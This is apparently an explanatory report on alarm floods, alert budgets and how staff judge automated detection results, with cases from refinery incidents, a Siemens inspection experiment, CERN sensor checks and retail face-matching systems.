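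On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed a refinery complex at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how staff shut down one unit after another during the morning but kept running the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into lighter products.

In that unit, the outlet valve of a vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons filled the vessel, then escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded some five hours after the trouble began, injuring 26 people.

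In the last 11 minutes, the two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. At 49 seconds per alarm, handling them all would have taken almost two hours, even with the work split evenly. The control screens also lacked an overview of the process that might have shown the operators that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving.

HSE separately lists as a failure the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had little chance of working out what was wrong by the last 11 minutes, but they had a much better chance of shutting the unit down safely in the hours before that. A factory can set a rule in advance for such cases. For instance, if more than ten alerts arrive in ten minutes and nobody has found the cause, staff could put the line into a state that engineers have already shown to be safe.

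A similar combination preceded a fire that killed two employees at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, or about 52 every ten minutes, and found that the alarms contributed to delays and errors in the response. The peak was 281 in ten minutes, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists. Hydrocarbon Processing's *US Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024) reports that the Board also found the refinery failed to shut down or switch to a safer mode in time.

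A monthly average can hide a flood like this. Twelve hours is 1.7% of a 30-day month, so a plant with no other floods would rate as "sub-optimal" in the table's last row, not "poor". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the body behind ISA-18.2 to set targets for individual floods, covering their number, length, alarm count and peak rate, according to its *Status Change Summary* on that recommendation. The refinery, now under another name, tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes and reviews each case, according to the Board's *Status Change Summary* on a related recommendation.

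### Setting an alert budget

An alert budget is the most alerts that a site will send one person in a given period. It equals the time the person can spare divided by the time each alert takes, including the walk to the machine. A line supervisor who can spare six minutes an hour and needs two minutes per alert can handle three alerts an hour, which is half the process industry's target rate.

The earlier example of 100,000 parts a day produced about 1,010 detections, or about seven every ten minutes over 24 hours. That is seven times the target for one operator, 3.5 times the manageable limit and 14 times the supervisor's budget. If the factory makes all its parts in one eight-hour shift, the rate rises to about 21 every ten minutes.

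If each part takes 30 seconds to recheck, a full-time inspector can check seven parts in three and a half minutes out of every ten. That leaves enough time, but looking at about 100 good parts for each bad one may still wear down the inspector's attention. The process benchmarks are therefore a better guide for people who have other work to do.

The limit on alerts has to cover every message the same person receives, including those about jams, empty hoppers and network faults. If the limit is three an hour and the supervisor already gets two from other equipment, the camera may add only one.

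Once a site knows how many alerts its staff can handle, it can work out what false alarm rate it can accept. The same rate produces very different workloads, depending on how often the system makes a decision.

| System | Decisions a day | False alarms a day at 0.1% | False alarms a day at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that checks a process every 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 | 29 |
| Camera that inspects 100,000 good parts | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
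| Camera that checks a press ten times a second | 864,000 | 864 | 8,640 |

The first row comes from Blakely's *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026). In the last row, one passing shadow may cause several false detections in successive images, so the software should combine them into a single alert before anyone counts the workload.

The budget also needs slack for bursts. If alerts arrive independently at an average of one per ten minutes, three or more will arrive in about 8% of ten-minute periods, or roughly 12 times a day. Real alerts often share a cause, so they cluster more than independent alerts would. A site should record the busiest ten minutes of each shift as well as the average.

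### What each remedy costs in misses

Before choosing a remedy, a site should remove alerts that have no defined response, in line with HSE's principles. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the few alarms that repeat most often, because fixing them takes little effort and removes a large part of the alarm load.

If there are still too many alerts, the site has several options. The table applies them to the 1,010 daily detections. The goal is 144 alerts a day, or one every ten minutes.

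| Remedy | Alerts a day | Cost in misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | The model misses 1% of defects, and overloaded staff may overlook more |
| Higher threshold | 144 | The model misses about 5% |
| Ranking, with only the top 144 shown | 144 | About 5% on a normal day, and far more during a bad batch |
| Grouping | Depends on how many share a cause | Staff may overlook a different problem inside a group |
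| Delay | Fewer brief alerts | The system misses real events that end before the delay does |
| Four people instead of one | About 250 each | None added |
| Automatic diversion to a recheck bin | Only when the bin fills unusually fast | None added, if staff check the bin |

#### A higher threshold

The 5% figure assumes that the scores of good and defective parts follow two bell curves of equal width. The original threshold catches 99% of defects and flags 1% of good parts. Raising it until the system sends 144 alerts a day cuts the catch rate to about 95%, so the factory misses a defective part about every two days instead of every ten. If each missed part costs $500, the extra misses cost about $200 a day. The change also eliminates 866 checks a day, so it saves money if a check costs more than about 23 cents. It would not be worthwhile for a brake part, where a missed defect could cost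 far more than $500.

Real detectors can lose much more. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested 11 detectors, with false alarms limited to 0.1%, on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered recordings of normal operation to imitate cyber attacks, for example by making a sensor drift or a flow oscillate, and then measured the share of altered readings that each detector flagged.

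On the simulator, the best classical statistical detector flagged essentially all the altered readings in six of seven kinds of attack. On the real facility, it did so in five, and its rate for the oscillating flow fell from 100% to 6%. The neural networks did worse. The better of the two flagged 90% of the readings from an unstable control loop on the simulator but 1% on the real facility. On both systems, every detector missed an attack that replaced live readings with old ones.

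The two processes differ in more ways than one being real and the other simulated, so the test can't show what caused the drop. The real facility also ran steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects that neural networks might do better in a plant that often starts up or changes products. The detectors' ranking carried over to some extent, but their detection rates did not. A buyer should therefore set a limit on alerts first, then ask each vendor how many real events its system catches within that limit on data from the buyer's own site.

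#### Ranking

A ranked list fixes the workload and lets the number of misses vary, while a threshold does the reverse. Suppose a bad batch brings 300 defective parts in one day. The higher threshold would send about 420 alerts, including about 285 of the defects. Even a perfectly ranked list of 144 would leave out 156 defects. The system should report how many cases fell below the cut-off, so staff can tell a bad day from a normal one.

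The French electricity company EDF uses ranking to check its forecasts of what power plants and reservoirs will do the next day. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, TAMIS, which summarises each day's 48 half-hourly values and compares them with three years of history. One detector measures how rare the values are, and another measures how far they go beyond past extremes. A third model combines the two scores, and experts receive a short daily report of only the most abnormal cases.

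The experts said the report reduced alert fatigue and let them concentrate on the most serious cases. The size of the improvement is unknown because Vautier and colleagues give no count of alerts or missed anomalies before and after. On the main set of 5,813 labelled days, TAMIS scored 0.84 on a measure of ranking quality for which a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.05. When the team applied the trained system to separate data from thermal plants, the score fell by about a third, though that set contained only 12 anomalies. Most false alarms came from conditions unlike those in the training data.

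Anomalies may also be rarer in daily use than in the labelled data, in which case a smaller share of the reported cases would be real. As with automatic clearing, staff cannot tell from the experts' answers which anomalies the ranking left out. A daily list works for forecasts or early bearing wear, which can wait until morning, but not for a jammed press.

#### Grouping and delay

Grouping can mean merging alerts that share a cause, or sorting a list by priority or type. Sorting keeps every alert visible. In an experiment with 20 alarms per ten minutes, students performed about 40% better with alarms grouped by priority than with a list in order of time, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Operators often say they prefer the list in order of time, so a factory should test the displays as well as ask staff for their opinion.

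Merging alerts reduces the number of messages but can hide information. If the software combines 50 scratches into one message about a worn guide rail, a crack in the 51st part should still raise its own alert. Stanton warns that alarm reduction schemes can deprive operators of information, and recommends defining and presenting alarms better from the start.

A short delay can reduce alerts as well as false stops. If a vibration reading must stay above its limit for 30 seconds before the system alerts anyone, short spikes no longer interrupt staff. But the system also misses any real fault that shows up for only 20 seconds, and every genuine alert arrives 30 seconds later. When a reading hovers around its limit, engineers can instead require it to fall well below the limit before the alarm resets. This prevents one problem from setting off dozens of alarms, and it doesn't delay the first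 one.

#### More staff or automatic handling

With four people on duty, each would get about 1.75 alerts per ten minutes, just within the manageable limit. Covering three shifts would take at least 12 people, and 99% of the alerts they checked would still be false, so distrust could grow as before. Extra staff also help less in a burst of alerts, when everyone is looking at symptoms of the same fault and someone has to work out how the symptoms are related.

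Automatic handling avoids interrupting staff for each suspect part. A gate can divert all 1,010 suspect parts to a recheck bin, and an inspector can go through them at a convenient time. The system needs to alert someone only if the bin fills much faster than usual, which may mean a bad batch or a dirty lens. This keeps the original threshold, with its 1% miss rate, and leaves the supervisor's alert budget for events that need a quick human decision. However, about 1,000 good parts a day wait in the bin.

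A site can compare possible changes before making any of them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking the alarms from the past month or year and working out how they would have looked with the proposed changes in place. For each change, staff can count the alerts each person would have received in the busiest ten minutes and the real events that nobody would have been alerted to.

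## How well factory staff judge what the system tells them

Staff can reach the wrong conclusion even when they have time to examine every alert. The override rate, the share of the system's recommendations or actions that people override, is the easiest figure to collect. By itself, it doesn't show whether staff are correcting the system's mistakes or adding their own.

### What an override rate hides

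*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To tell them apart, a factory has to find out afterwards whether the system was right, then count the cases in a two-by-two table of right or wrong advice against whether staff accepted or rejected it.

Suppose two shifts each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each shift overrides 50.

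| | Shift A follows | Shift A overrides | Shift B follows | Shift B overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System right (950) | 945 | 5 | 905 | 45 |
| System wrong (50) | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Both shifts override the system 5% of the time, but shift A makes 10 wrong decisions and shift B makes 90. Without any review, the system would have made 50, so shift A's overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions and shift B's increase it.

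A low override rate is just as ambiguous. A rate of 1% could mean that the system is wrong 1% of the time and staff catch every mistake, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and staff catch one mistake in ten.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong ones that staff override, and *r* the share of right ones that they override. The override rate is *ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*. If the only choices are to accept or reject an item, review reduces the number of errors only when

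*ew* > (1 − *e*)*r*, which means *w* / *r* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

If the system is wrong 10% of the time, staff overrides reduce errors only if staff are more than nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely, so a more accurate system is harder for staff to improve on. This rule counts all errors equally, so a factory where a miss costs far more than a false alarm should weight them by cost.

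In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, a total of 30.5%. They therefore responded correctly in only 63.9% of trials, and would have done better by always following the AI. The override rate was about 35% with the first of four interfaces and 26% with the fourth. Participants made more correct decisions with the fourth because they followed more of all advice, most of which was right, and not because they had become better at recognising bad advice.

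It also helps to record what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first judgement matched the AI's. If the model misses a crack and the inspector agrees, the inspector may have seen the crack and deferred to the model, or may have missed it anyway and need training or better lighting. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore measures acceptance only in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

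Managers should be careful about judging individual inspectors by how often they override the system. In a workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), 24.7% of workers with AI assistance did at least as well as the AI alone. The share fell to 18.5% when an HR specialist could see how much the workers relied on the AI. Inspectors who know managers are tracking their overrides may likewise reject good advice to look independent, or accept bad advice to look cooperative.

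### The Siemens heatmap experiment

The best evidence from a factory comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In 2021, the researchers asked workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to inspect photographs of circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 images, 28 of which showed a defect. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience.

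An AI model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but did not say how accurate it was. They randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, which coloured the areas where the model suspected a defect.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved everything would score 50%, even though 86% of the boards were good. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

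| | AI alone | Workers shown the score | Workers also shown the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct predictions overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Override rate | – | About 8.5% | About 3.8% |
| Errors in 200 images | 5 | About 13 | About 3 |

Adding a person lowered balanced accuracy by 7 percentage points in one design and raised it by 0.7 points in the other. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heatmap did not noticeably slow people down.

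A review is useful only if workers correct more errors than they introduce. The AI was right on 195 images and wrong on five, so workers had to be more than 39 times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a correct one. Those who saw only the score were about 13 times as likely, while those who saw the heatmap were about 70 times as likely. This explains why the heatmap group did much better even though it overruled the AI less often.

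The main problem in the score-only group was distrust of the AI. On average, these workers missed about five of the 28 defects, and the AI had correctly flagged at least four of those five. The score didn't show them where the defect was, so they apparently relied on their own inspection.

Even with the heatmap, workers found no more defects than the AI did. They caught nearly all the defects it missed but approved about two boards that it had rightly flagged. They did slightly better overall because they rejected less than one good board on average, while the AI rejected three. A factory that cares mainly about escaped defects could recheck every board on which the worker and the AI disagree, which would be about eight boards in 200 with the heatmap. If the rechecks were accurate, only about one error in every 1,300 boards would remain.

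The experiment covered only one shift at one factory, and its 35-minute session was too short for workers to tire, or to grow complacent as they might after months with a reliable model. Workers saw a higher share of defective boards (14%) than they normally would. The figures for overruling wrong predictions are based on the same five images. The researchers also excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board, although a factory would want to know about inspectors who do that. The main result held in a check that included these workers.

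The heatmap's benefit over the score alone is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. The 0.7-point lead over the AI alone is much less certain.

Many studies don't compare people using AI with the AI alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical research, people did better with AI than without it in 76 of 87 comparisons. This supports giving inspectors the AI, but it doesn't show that inspectors improve on the AI alone. A buyer deciding whether to require human approval should ask for results for people alone, the AI alone, and both together.

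### When a highlight misleads

Senoner and colleagues also ran the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy followed the same order, at 82.2% for the AI alone, 79.1% for radiologists who saw its score and 83.8% for those who also saw a heatmap. But radiologists with the heatmap overruled 50.8% of the AI's mistakes, while those without it overruled 57.7%. The heatmap group did better overall because they followed more of the AI's correct predictions.

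Heatmaps may have worked better on circuit boards because the workers could easily check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A worker can look at the coloured area and see whether a component is missing, but a faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous even when someone knows where to look.

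Highlighting a suspected defect can reduce inspection errors, but it can also draw attention away from the real defect. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In the first of two experiments, 30 volunteers looked for small faults in images of moulds that each held 81 chocolate bars. In trials with AI support, a message showed whether the AI had found a fault, and in half of these trials a red box also marked the suspected bar. The boxes cut the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7%.

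In one trial in ten, however, the researchers deliberately put the box around a good bar when the fault was elsewhere. The AI's verdict of "faulty" was correct, but volunteers made more errors with the misplaced box than with no box. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould. They had probably checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm.

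Before relying on heatmaps, a factory should measure how often they cover the actual defect. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) recommends testing heatmaps against controls, including random ones. Staff should also know that a highlight is only a place to start looking. After an inspector judges a highlighted area sound, the screen could prompt the inspector to look quickly over the whole part before it accepts an approval.

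### Trusting the system too much

The Siemens workers overruled too much good advice, but people in other experiments relied too much on the system. According to *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), people in classic experiments with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report, and did worse than people without the aid. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a review which found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone does not prevent it.

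Newer evidence suggests that over-reliance is weaker when people do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all involved experts doing tasks that fitted their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both military cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

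A factory therefore can't assume that its staff trust the system too much, or too little. Their trust may also change with experience, since staff come to distrust a system that gives false alarms and grow complacent after a long run of good advice.

Staff may also let a system's mistakes stand because correcting them takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If approving a part takes one click but overriding the system requires a form and a supervisor's signature, the override rate partly reflects staff's reluctance to do the paperwork. Approving and overriding should take about the same effort, and staff can explain a sample of both kinds of decision later.

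Reviewers also need enough information to disagree with the AI. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people searched for defects in video games. AI help improved their accuracy overall, but accuracy fell when the AI described or classified a defect wrongly. Participants who also received background knowledge coped better with its mistakes. A factory could provide similar help by showing a photograph of a sound part and the written limits for scratches on the same screen as the AI's verdict.

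### Why reviewers miss rare defects

*DVQI* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites research at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States which found that human inspectors, working without AI, miss 20% to 30% of defects across several kinds of inspection. Chung and colleagues work for DarwinAI, which developed the inspection system they describe, so they have an interest in showing that people miss defects. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a human reviewer will catch every defect.

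Rare defects are harder to catch because someone who has just seen 500 good parts expects the next one to be good and usually stops looking sooner. An AI that removes most of the obvious defects can make the remaining parts even more monotonous to inspect. At Silverline, operators looked at the cooker hoods less often, but that doesn't show how many of the defects missed by the model they would still notice.

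A recent mistake can briefly restore attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the work was not inspection, so this is only weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Participants who missed a defect often still felt very confident, so asking inspectors whether they are paying attention is a poor check.

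### Advice during an emergency

A control-room operator has to find the cause of a problem and correct it while conditions keep changing. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how four levels of support affected people running a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, had an average age of 25, and the analysis included 87 of them.

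The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures, and the second had a system that filtered and prioritised alarms. The third group had the same alarm system, plus on-screen procedures. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI system that detected the fault early, described the possible consequences and listed the steps to recover. Each participant faced an easy, a moderate and a hard scenario. In the hard one, they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

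Almost everyone succeeded in the easy scenario. The table shows the chances of success in the other two scenarios, as estimated by two statistical models fitted to the same data.

| Support | Moderate, first model | Moderate, second model | Hard, first model | Hard, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Also on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
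| Also AI advice | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

In the moderate scenario, participants with AI advice responded faster and adjusted the controls more accurately than those with on-screen procedures alone. In the hard scenario, the two models gave conflicting results on whether the advice helped. Error rates did not differ significantly between the third and fourth groups in a direct comparison, but with about 21 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

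Prioritising alarms, by contrast, significantly reduced errors in the hard scenario. The number of alarms and the scenario were the two best predictors of error in both models. Participants' mistakes probably caused some of the alarms, so the link overstates how far reducing alarms would reduce errors. Even so, a site should probably reduce its alarms before it buys an AI adviser.

How quickly participants first responded did not help predict whether they made an error, so a factory that rewards staff for acknowledging alerts quickly may be measuring the wrong thing. Experienced plant operators might use the AI's advice differently from these students, who had just learned the simulator.

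### Losing the skill to do without it

If the system fails, people may have to do a job they no longer practise. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes a study in which students who practised with AI did better during practice, but scored 17% worse than others in exams without it. Students still learning a skill differ from inspectors who have used one for years, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a factory. But the study does show that good results with AI can hide a loss of ability without it.

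Inspectors who check only flagged parts may keep their skill at spotting the defects that the model can detect, because they still get practice with them. They may lose their skill at spotting the defects that a person would be there to catch, because the model wrongly clears those parts and the inspectors never see them.

New inspectors face a bigger problem because they may never learn to search a whole part, so they could spend their first weeks inspecting without the system. Experienced staff could also inspect without it for an hour or two each month, as a test, using parts whose condition the factory already knows. If the share of defects they find falls from one test to the next, the factory can no longer count on manual inspection as its backup, even if it is still listed as the backup in the written procedure.

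### Mixing in parts that the system did not flag

An inspector who sees only flagged items soon learns that the system has flagged every one of them. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes a system designed to avoid this at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN takes hundreds of microscope images of each silicon sensor for a particle detector to check for scratches and dust. An AI model selects the suspicious images for an inspector, and the software adds 10% of the normal ones. The inspector can confirm or reject the model's marks and add any it missed.

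The researchers added the normal images because they expected inspectors who saw only the images the model selected to approve them all. On 5,030 images from the working system, the model missed 12 (2.5%) of the images with anomalies. Ten of the 12 showed light scratches or small dust particles, and two showed new kinds of anomaly. About 85% of the images needed no human inspection.

The model selected about 750 images, of which about 62% had an anomaly. Adding a tenth of the remaining 4,300 or so would give the inspector about 430 more images to check, but they would contain only about one of the model's 12 misses. The main purpose of the mix is to keep inspectors from assuming the answer and to estimate how often the model misses an anomaly. Grönroos and colleagues did not compare inspectors with and without the extra images, so how much the mix improves attention is unknown.

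Checking a random tenth of the cleared parts works less well when defects are very rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 parts a day, the inspector would check nearly 9,900 cleared parts a day and find a missed defect about once every 100 days. A smaller random sample, mixed with some parts that have known defects, would give the inspector more practice for less work. Airport security uses a similar method when it inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

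Planted defects also measure an inspector's catch rate. If an inspector finds 54 of 60, the true rate for such defects probably lies between 80% and 95%. The test should include faint and unusual defects, particularly ones the model has missed before, because easy examples would overstate how well the inspector does on the real job. Planting images is safer than planting physical parts, which someone would have to mark and count so that none reached a customer. Staff should know about the test and be told straight away when they miss a planted defect, because the purpose is to restore their attention, not to catch them out.

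The test works only if the screen doesn't reveal which items the model flagged. Inspectors could record their own verdict before seeing the model's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a known way to reduce over-reliance. This takes longer and hides the heatmap when it would help most, so a factory may prefer to do it for only a few items an hour. The inspectors' first verdicts on those items are also needed to interpret the override rate.

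The same care applies when a supplier retrains its model on staff decisions. Chung and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.11% at one electronics manufacturer, down from 1.72% in their own tests, and credit feedback from operators. As with automatic clearing, this feedback reveals little about the defects the system misses. If operators approve a bad board, the next version may learn to do the same. Someone should recheck a sample of staff decisions before they are used for training, including some where the operator and the system agreed.

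## Face-matching alerts in shops

Shop staff also have to judge a system's alerts, and if they misjudge a face match, they may order an innocent customer to leave. The public record on three retailers shows how this happens: the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the New Zealand supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island, and the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's. All three used the technology only to flag people, so employees made every decision to confront someone.

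### From the watchlist to the shopper

Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 stores, sets out its procedure in its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). After an assault, a threat or a high-value theft, an employee takes an image of the offender's face from the store's security video and adds it to that store's watchlist. Two employees must first check that the evidence supports the entry and that the image is clear. The software turns the image into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face.

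Cameras photograph everyone who comes in. The software makes a template of each face and scores its similarity to each template on the watchlist. If no score reaches 93%, the software deletes the image within 60 seconds. If one does, it alerts staff, and two trained employees compare the images. Staff act on the match only if both employees accept it, and may then watch or approach the person.

Facewatch, the company that supplies Sainsbury's, puts each possible match through two algorithms and a human review before alerting the shop. A manager at the shop is then supposed to review the match again.

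A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong accusation. A shop may list someone who did nothing. A blurred image may resemble many people, and the software may give a stranger a high score. A reviewer may then agree with the software. Even when the alert is correct, staff may confront the wrong person. Both companies blame this last mistake for the ejections at Sainsbury's.

### Rite Aid's unchecked alerts

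Rite Aid used face matching in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 without telling customers. According to the FTC, Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the images were low quality because they came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories.

When the software found a match, it sent an alert with an instruction to employees' work phones. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Staff who followed it without checking the match were carrying out the software's decision.

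The matches were often implausible. In one five-day period, a single image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores between New York and Seattle. In May 2020, Rite Aid staff in the Bronx uploaded a photo that produced more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. That photo accounted for nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in those months, so the chain must have received more than 20,000 over that time.

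A simple automatic rule could have stopped both floods of alerts, for example by suspending any image that matches people in distant cities on the same day. The FTC counts thousands of false matches, but nobody can work out what share of the alerts were false because Rite Aid kept no accurate record of what happened after each one. The company later switched to a system that let staff report a "bad match" and required them to do so, but according to the FTC, it did nothing to enforce this.

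Rite Aid's staff had little reason to doubt an alert. Their training covered how to use the website and add people to the list, but mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. One supplier disclaimed any responsibility for accuracy in its contract, and Rite Aid deployed the product without asking for test results. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families and called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones.

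These are the FTC's allegations, which no court tested at trial because Rite Aid settled in December 2023. The settlement bans the company from using face matching for security for five years. If it later uses any biometric security system, it must test the system's accuracy beforehand, tell people in writing when it adds them to the system's list or acts against them, and shut the system down if it can't control the risk to customers.

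### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs North Island tested a much stricter procedure in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner held an inquiry alongside the trial. Its *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the cameras made 225,972,004 face scans, many of them of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts, or roughly one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts (69%) as matches.

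All the alerts had scored at least 90%, the threshold when the trial began. After two misidentifications, Foodstuffs raised the threshold to 92.5%, according to the law firm Simpson Grierson. The threshold has since risen to 93%.

The other 534 alerts are the best available measure of the errors staff caught. Some may have been real matches that staff couldn't confirm, perhaps because the person had already left. But if all 534 were false, a system that acted by itself would have confronted or barred hundreds of innocent people.

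#### How many people staff wrongly approached

Staff approached someone after about half of the alerts, roughly 870 times. Foodstuffs first announced one misidentification and four cases in which staff had established a customer's identity by speaking to them. Consumer NZ pointed out in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that those four were also mistakes. Foodstuffs North Island acknowledges in *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) that Scarlatti, an analytics firm it paid to evaluate the trial, later found nine mistakes. In two of the nine cases, staff asked the person to leave.

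Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the commissioner's full report, which estimates that in up to 13 cases staff approached someone without two people verifying the match, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 31 cases, staff approached someone but didn't record whether the match was right. In 73 more, the notes leave it unclear whether the match was right and whether anyone approached the person.

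| What the count includes | Cases | Share of about 870 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Company's first announcement | 5 | 0.6% |
| Wrong person approached, according to the evaluator | 9 | 1.0% |
| Failures of verification, according to the inquiry | Up to 13 | 1.5% |
| The same, plus all unclear records | Up to 117 | 13% |

An incomplete note doesn't prove whether staff approached the right person, so Sagen goes too far in treating all 117 as failures, but the 1% figure is still a minimum. Foodstuffs said it had been right "over 98% of the time", but that figure describes the outcome after staff had checked the alerts, not the accuracy of the alerts themselves.

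Staff at an average store received about one alert every three days, so overload can't explain the mistakes. Lack of practice might explain them, since each trained employee would have checked only a few matches a month. The inquiry found that Foodstuffs should have looked for poor watchlist images before the trial began, and it named this as one of four causes of a serious misidentification. In Rotorua, staff served a trespass notice on a Māori woman even though she showed them identification, and a second check is of little use if staff won't change their minds after seeing such evidence.

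The evaluator attributed all nine mistakes to the human process. But according to Consumer NZ, the software had matched the wrong person in at least the first five. Those mistakes required both a software error and a human one, and a better threshold or a clearer photo might have prevented the software error.

#### Whether serious harm fell

Scarlatti estimated that the system reduced serious harm by 16%, or about 100 incidents, including assaults, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct. Scarlatti attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders early, and the rest to offenders staying away. The commissioner accepted that the trial had been effective and lawful, but asked for "a degree of caution" about the results because the software lacked New Zealand training data and might be less reliable for Māori and Pacific people.

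Critics doubt that the trial could show much. It was meant to compare stores that used face matching with stores that didn't, but Sagen points out that the comparison stores gradually lost interest and reported less. The evaluator had to rely mainly on changes over time in stores that weren't randomly assigned. Such a comparison can't fully separate the cameras' effect from that of new guards, a police operation or a few arrests.

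Consumer NZ objected that the company's early estimate of 130 prevented incidents of assault and abuse in 25 stores equalled the number that all 320 of its stores had recorded in an earlier six-month period. The final estimate of 100 prevented incidents, a 16% reduction, implies that the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 625, far more than that earlier total for all 320. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the evaluation also counted disorderly conduct and the trial stores may have recorded incidents more carefully, but the result depends heavily on what staff wrote down.

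Foodstuffs has kept using the system. By July 2026, the same evaluator put the reduction at 13% for serious harm, 23% for shoplifting and 31% for breaches of trespass notices. The longer period makes it less likely that the reduction was due to chance, but it doesn't fix the problems with the comparison group.

Nobody recorded the ethnicity of the people staff wrongly approached, so the trial can't show whether mistakes fell more heavily on some groups. There is also no count of how often guards without the system accuse the wrong person from memory. The evaluator's best judgement, which Sagen quotes from the inquiry, was that the system probably increases false approaches because it leads staff to approach more people.

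### Sainsbury's and the wrong person in the aisle

Sainsbury's began using Facewatch in two stores in September 2025. Sainsbury's reports that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour in those stores fell by 46%, and that 92% of offenders did not return. The system was running in more than 55 stores by early July 2026, and the company planned to add about 150 more by Christmas.

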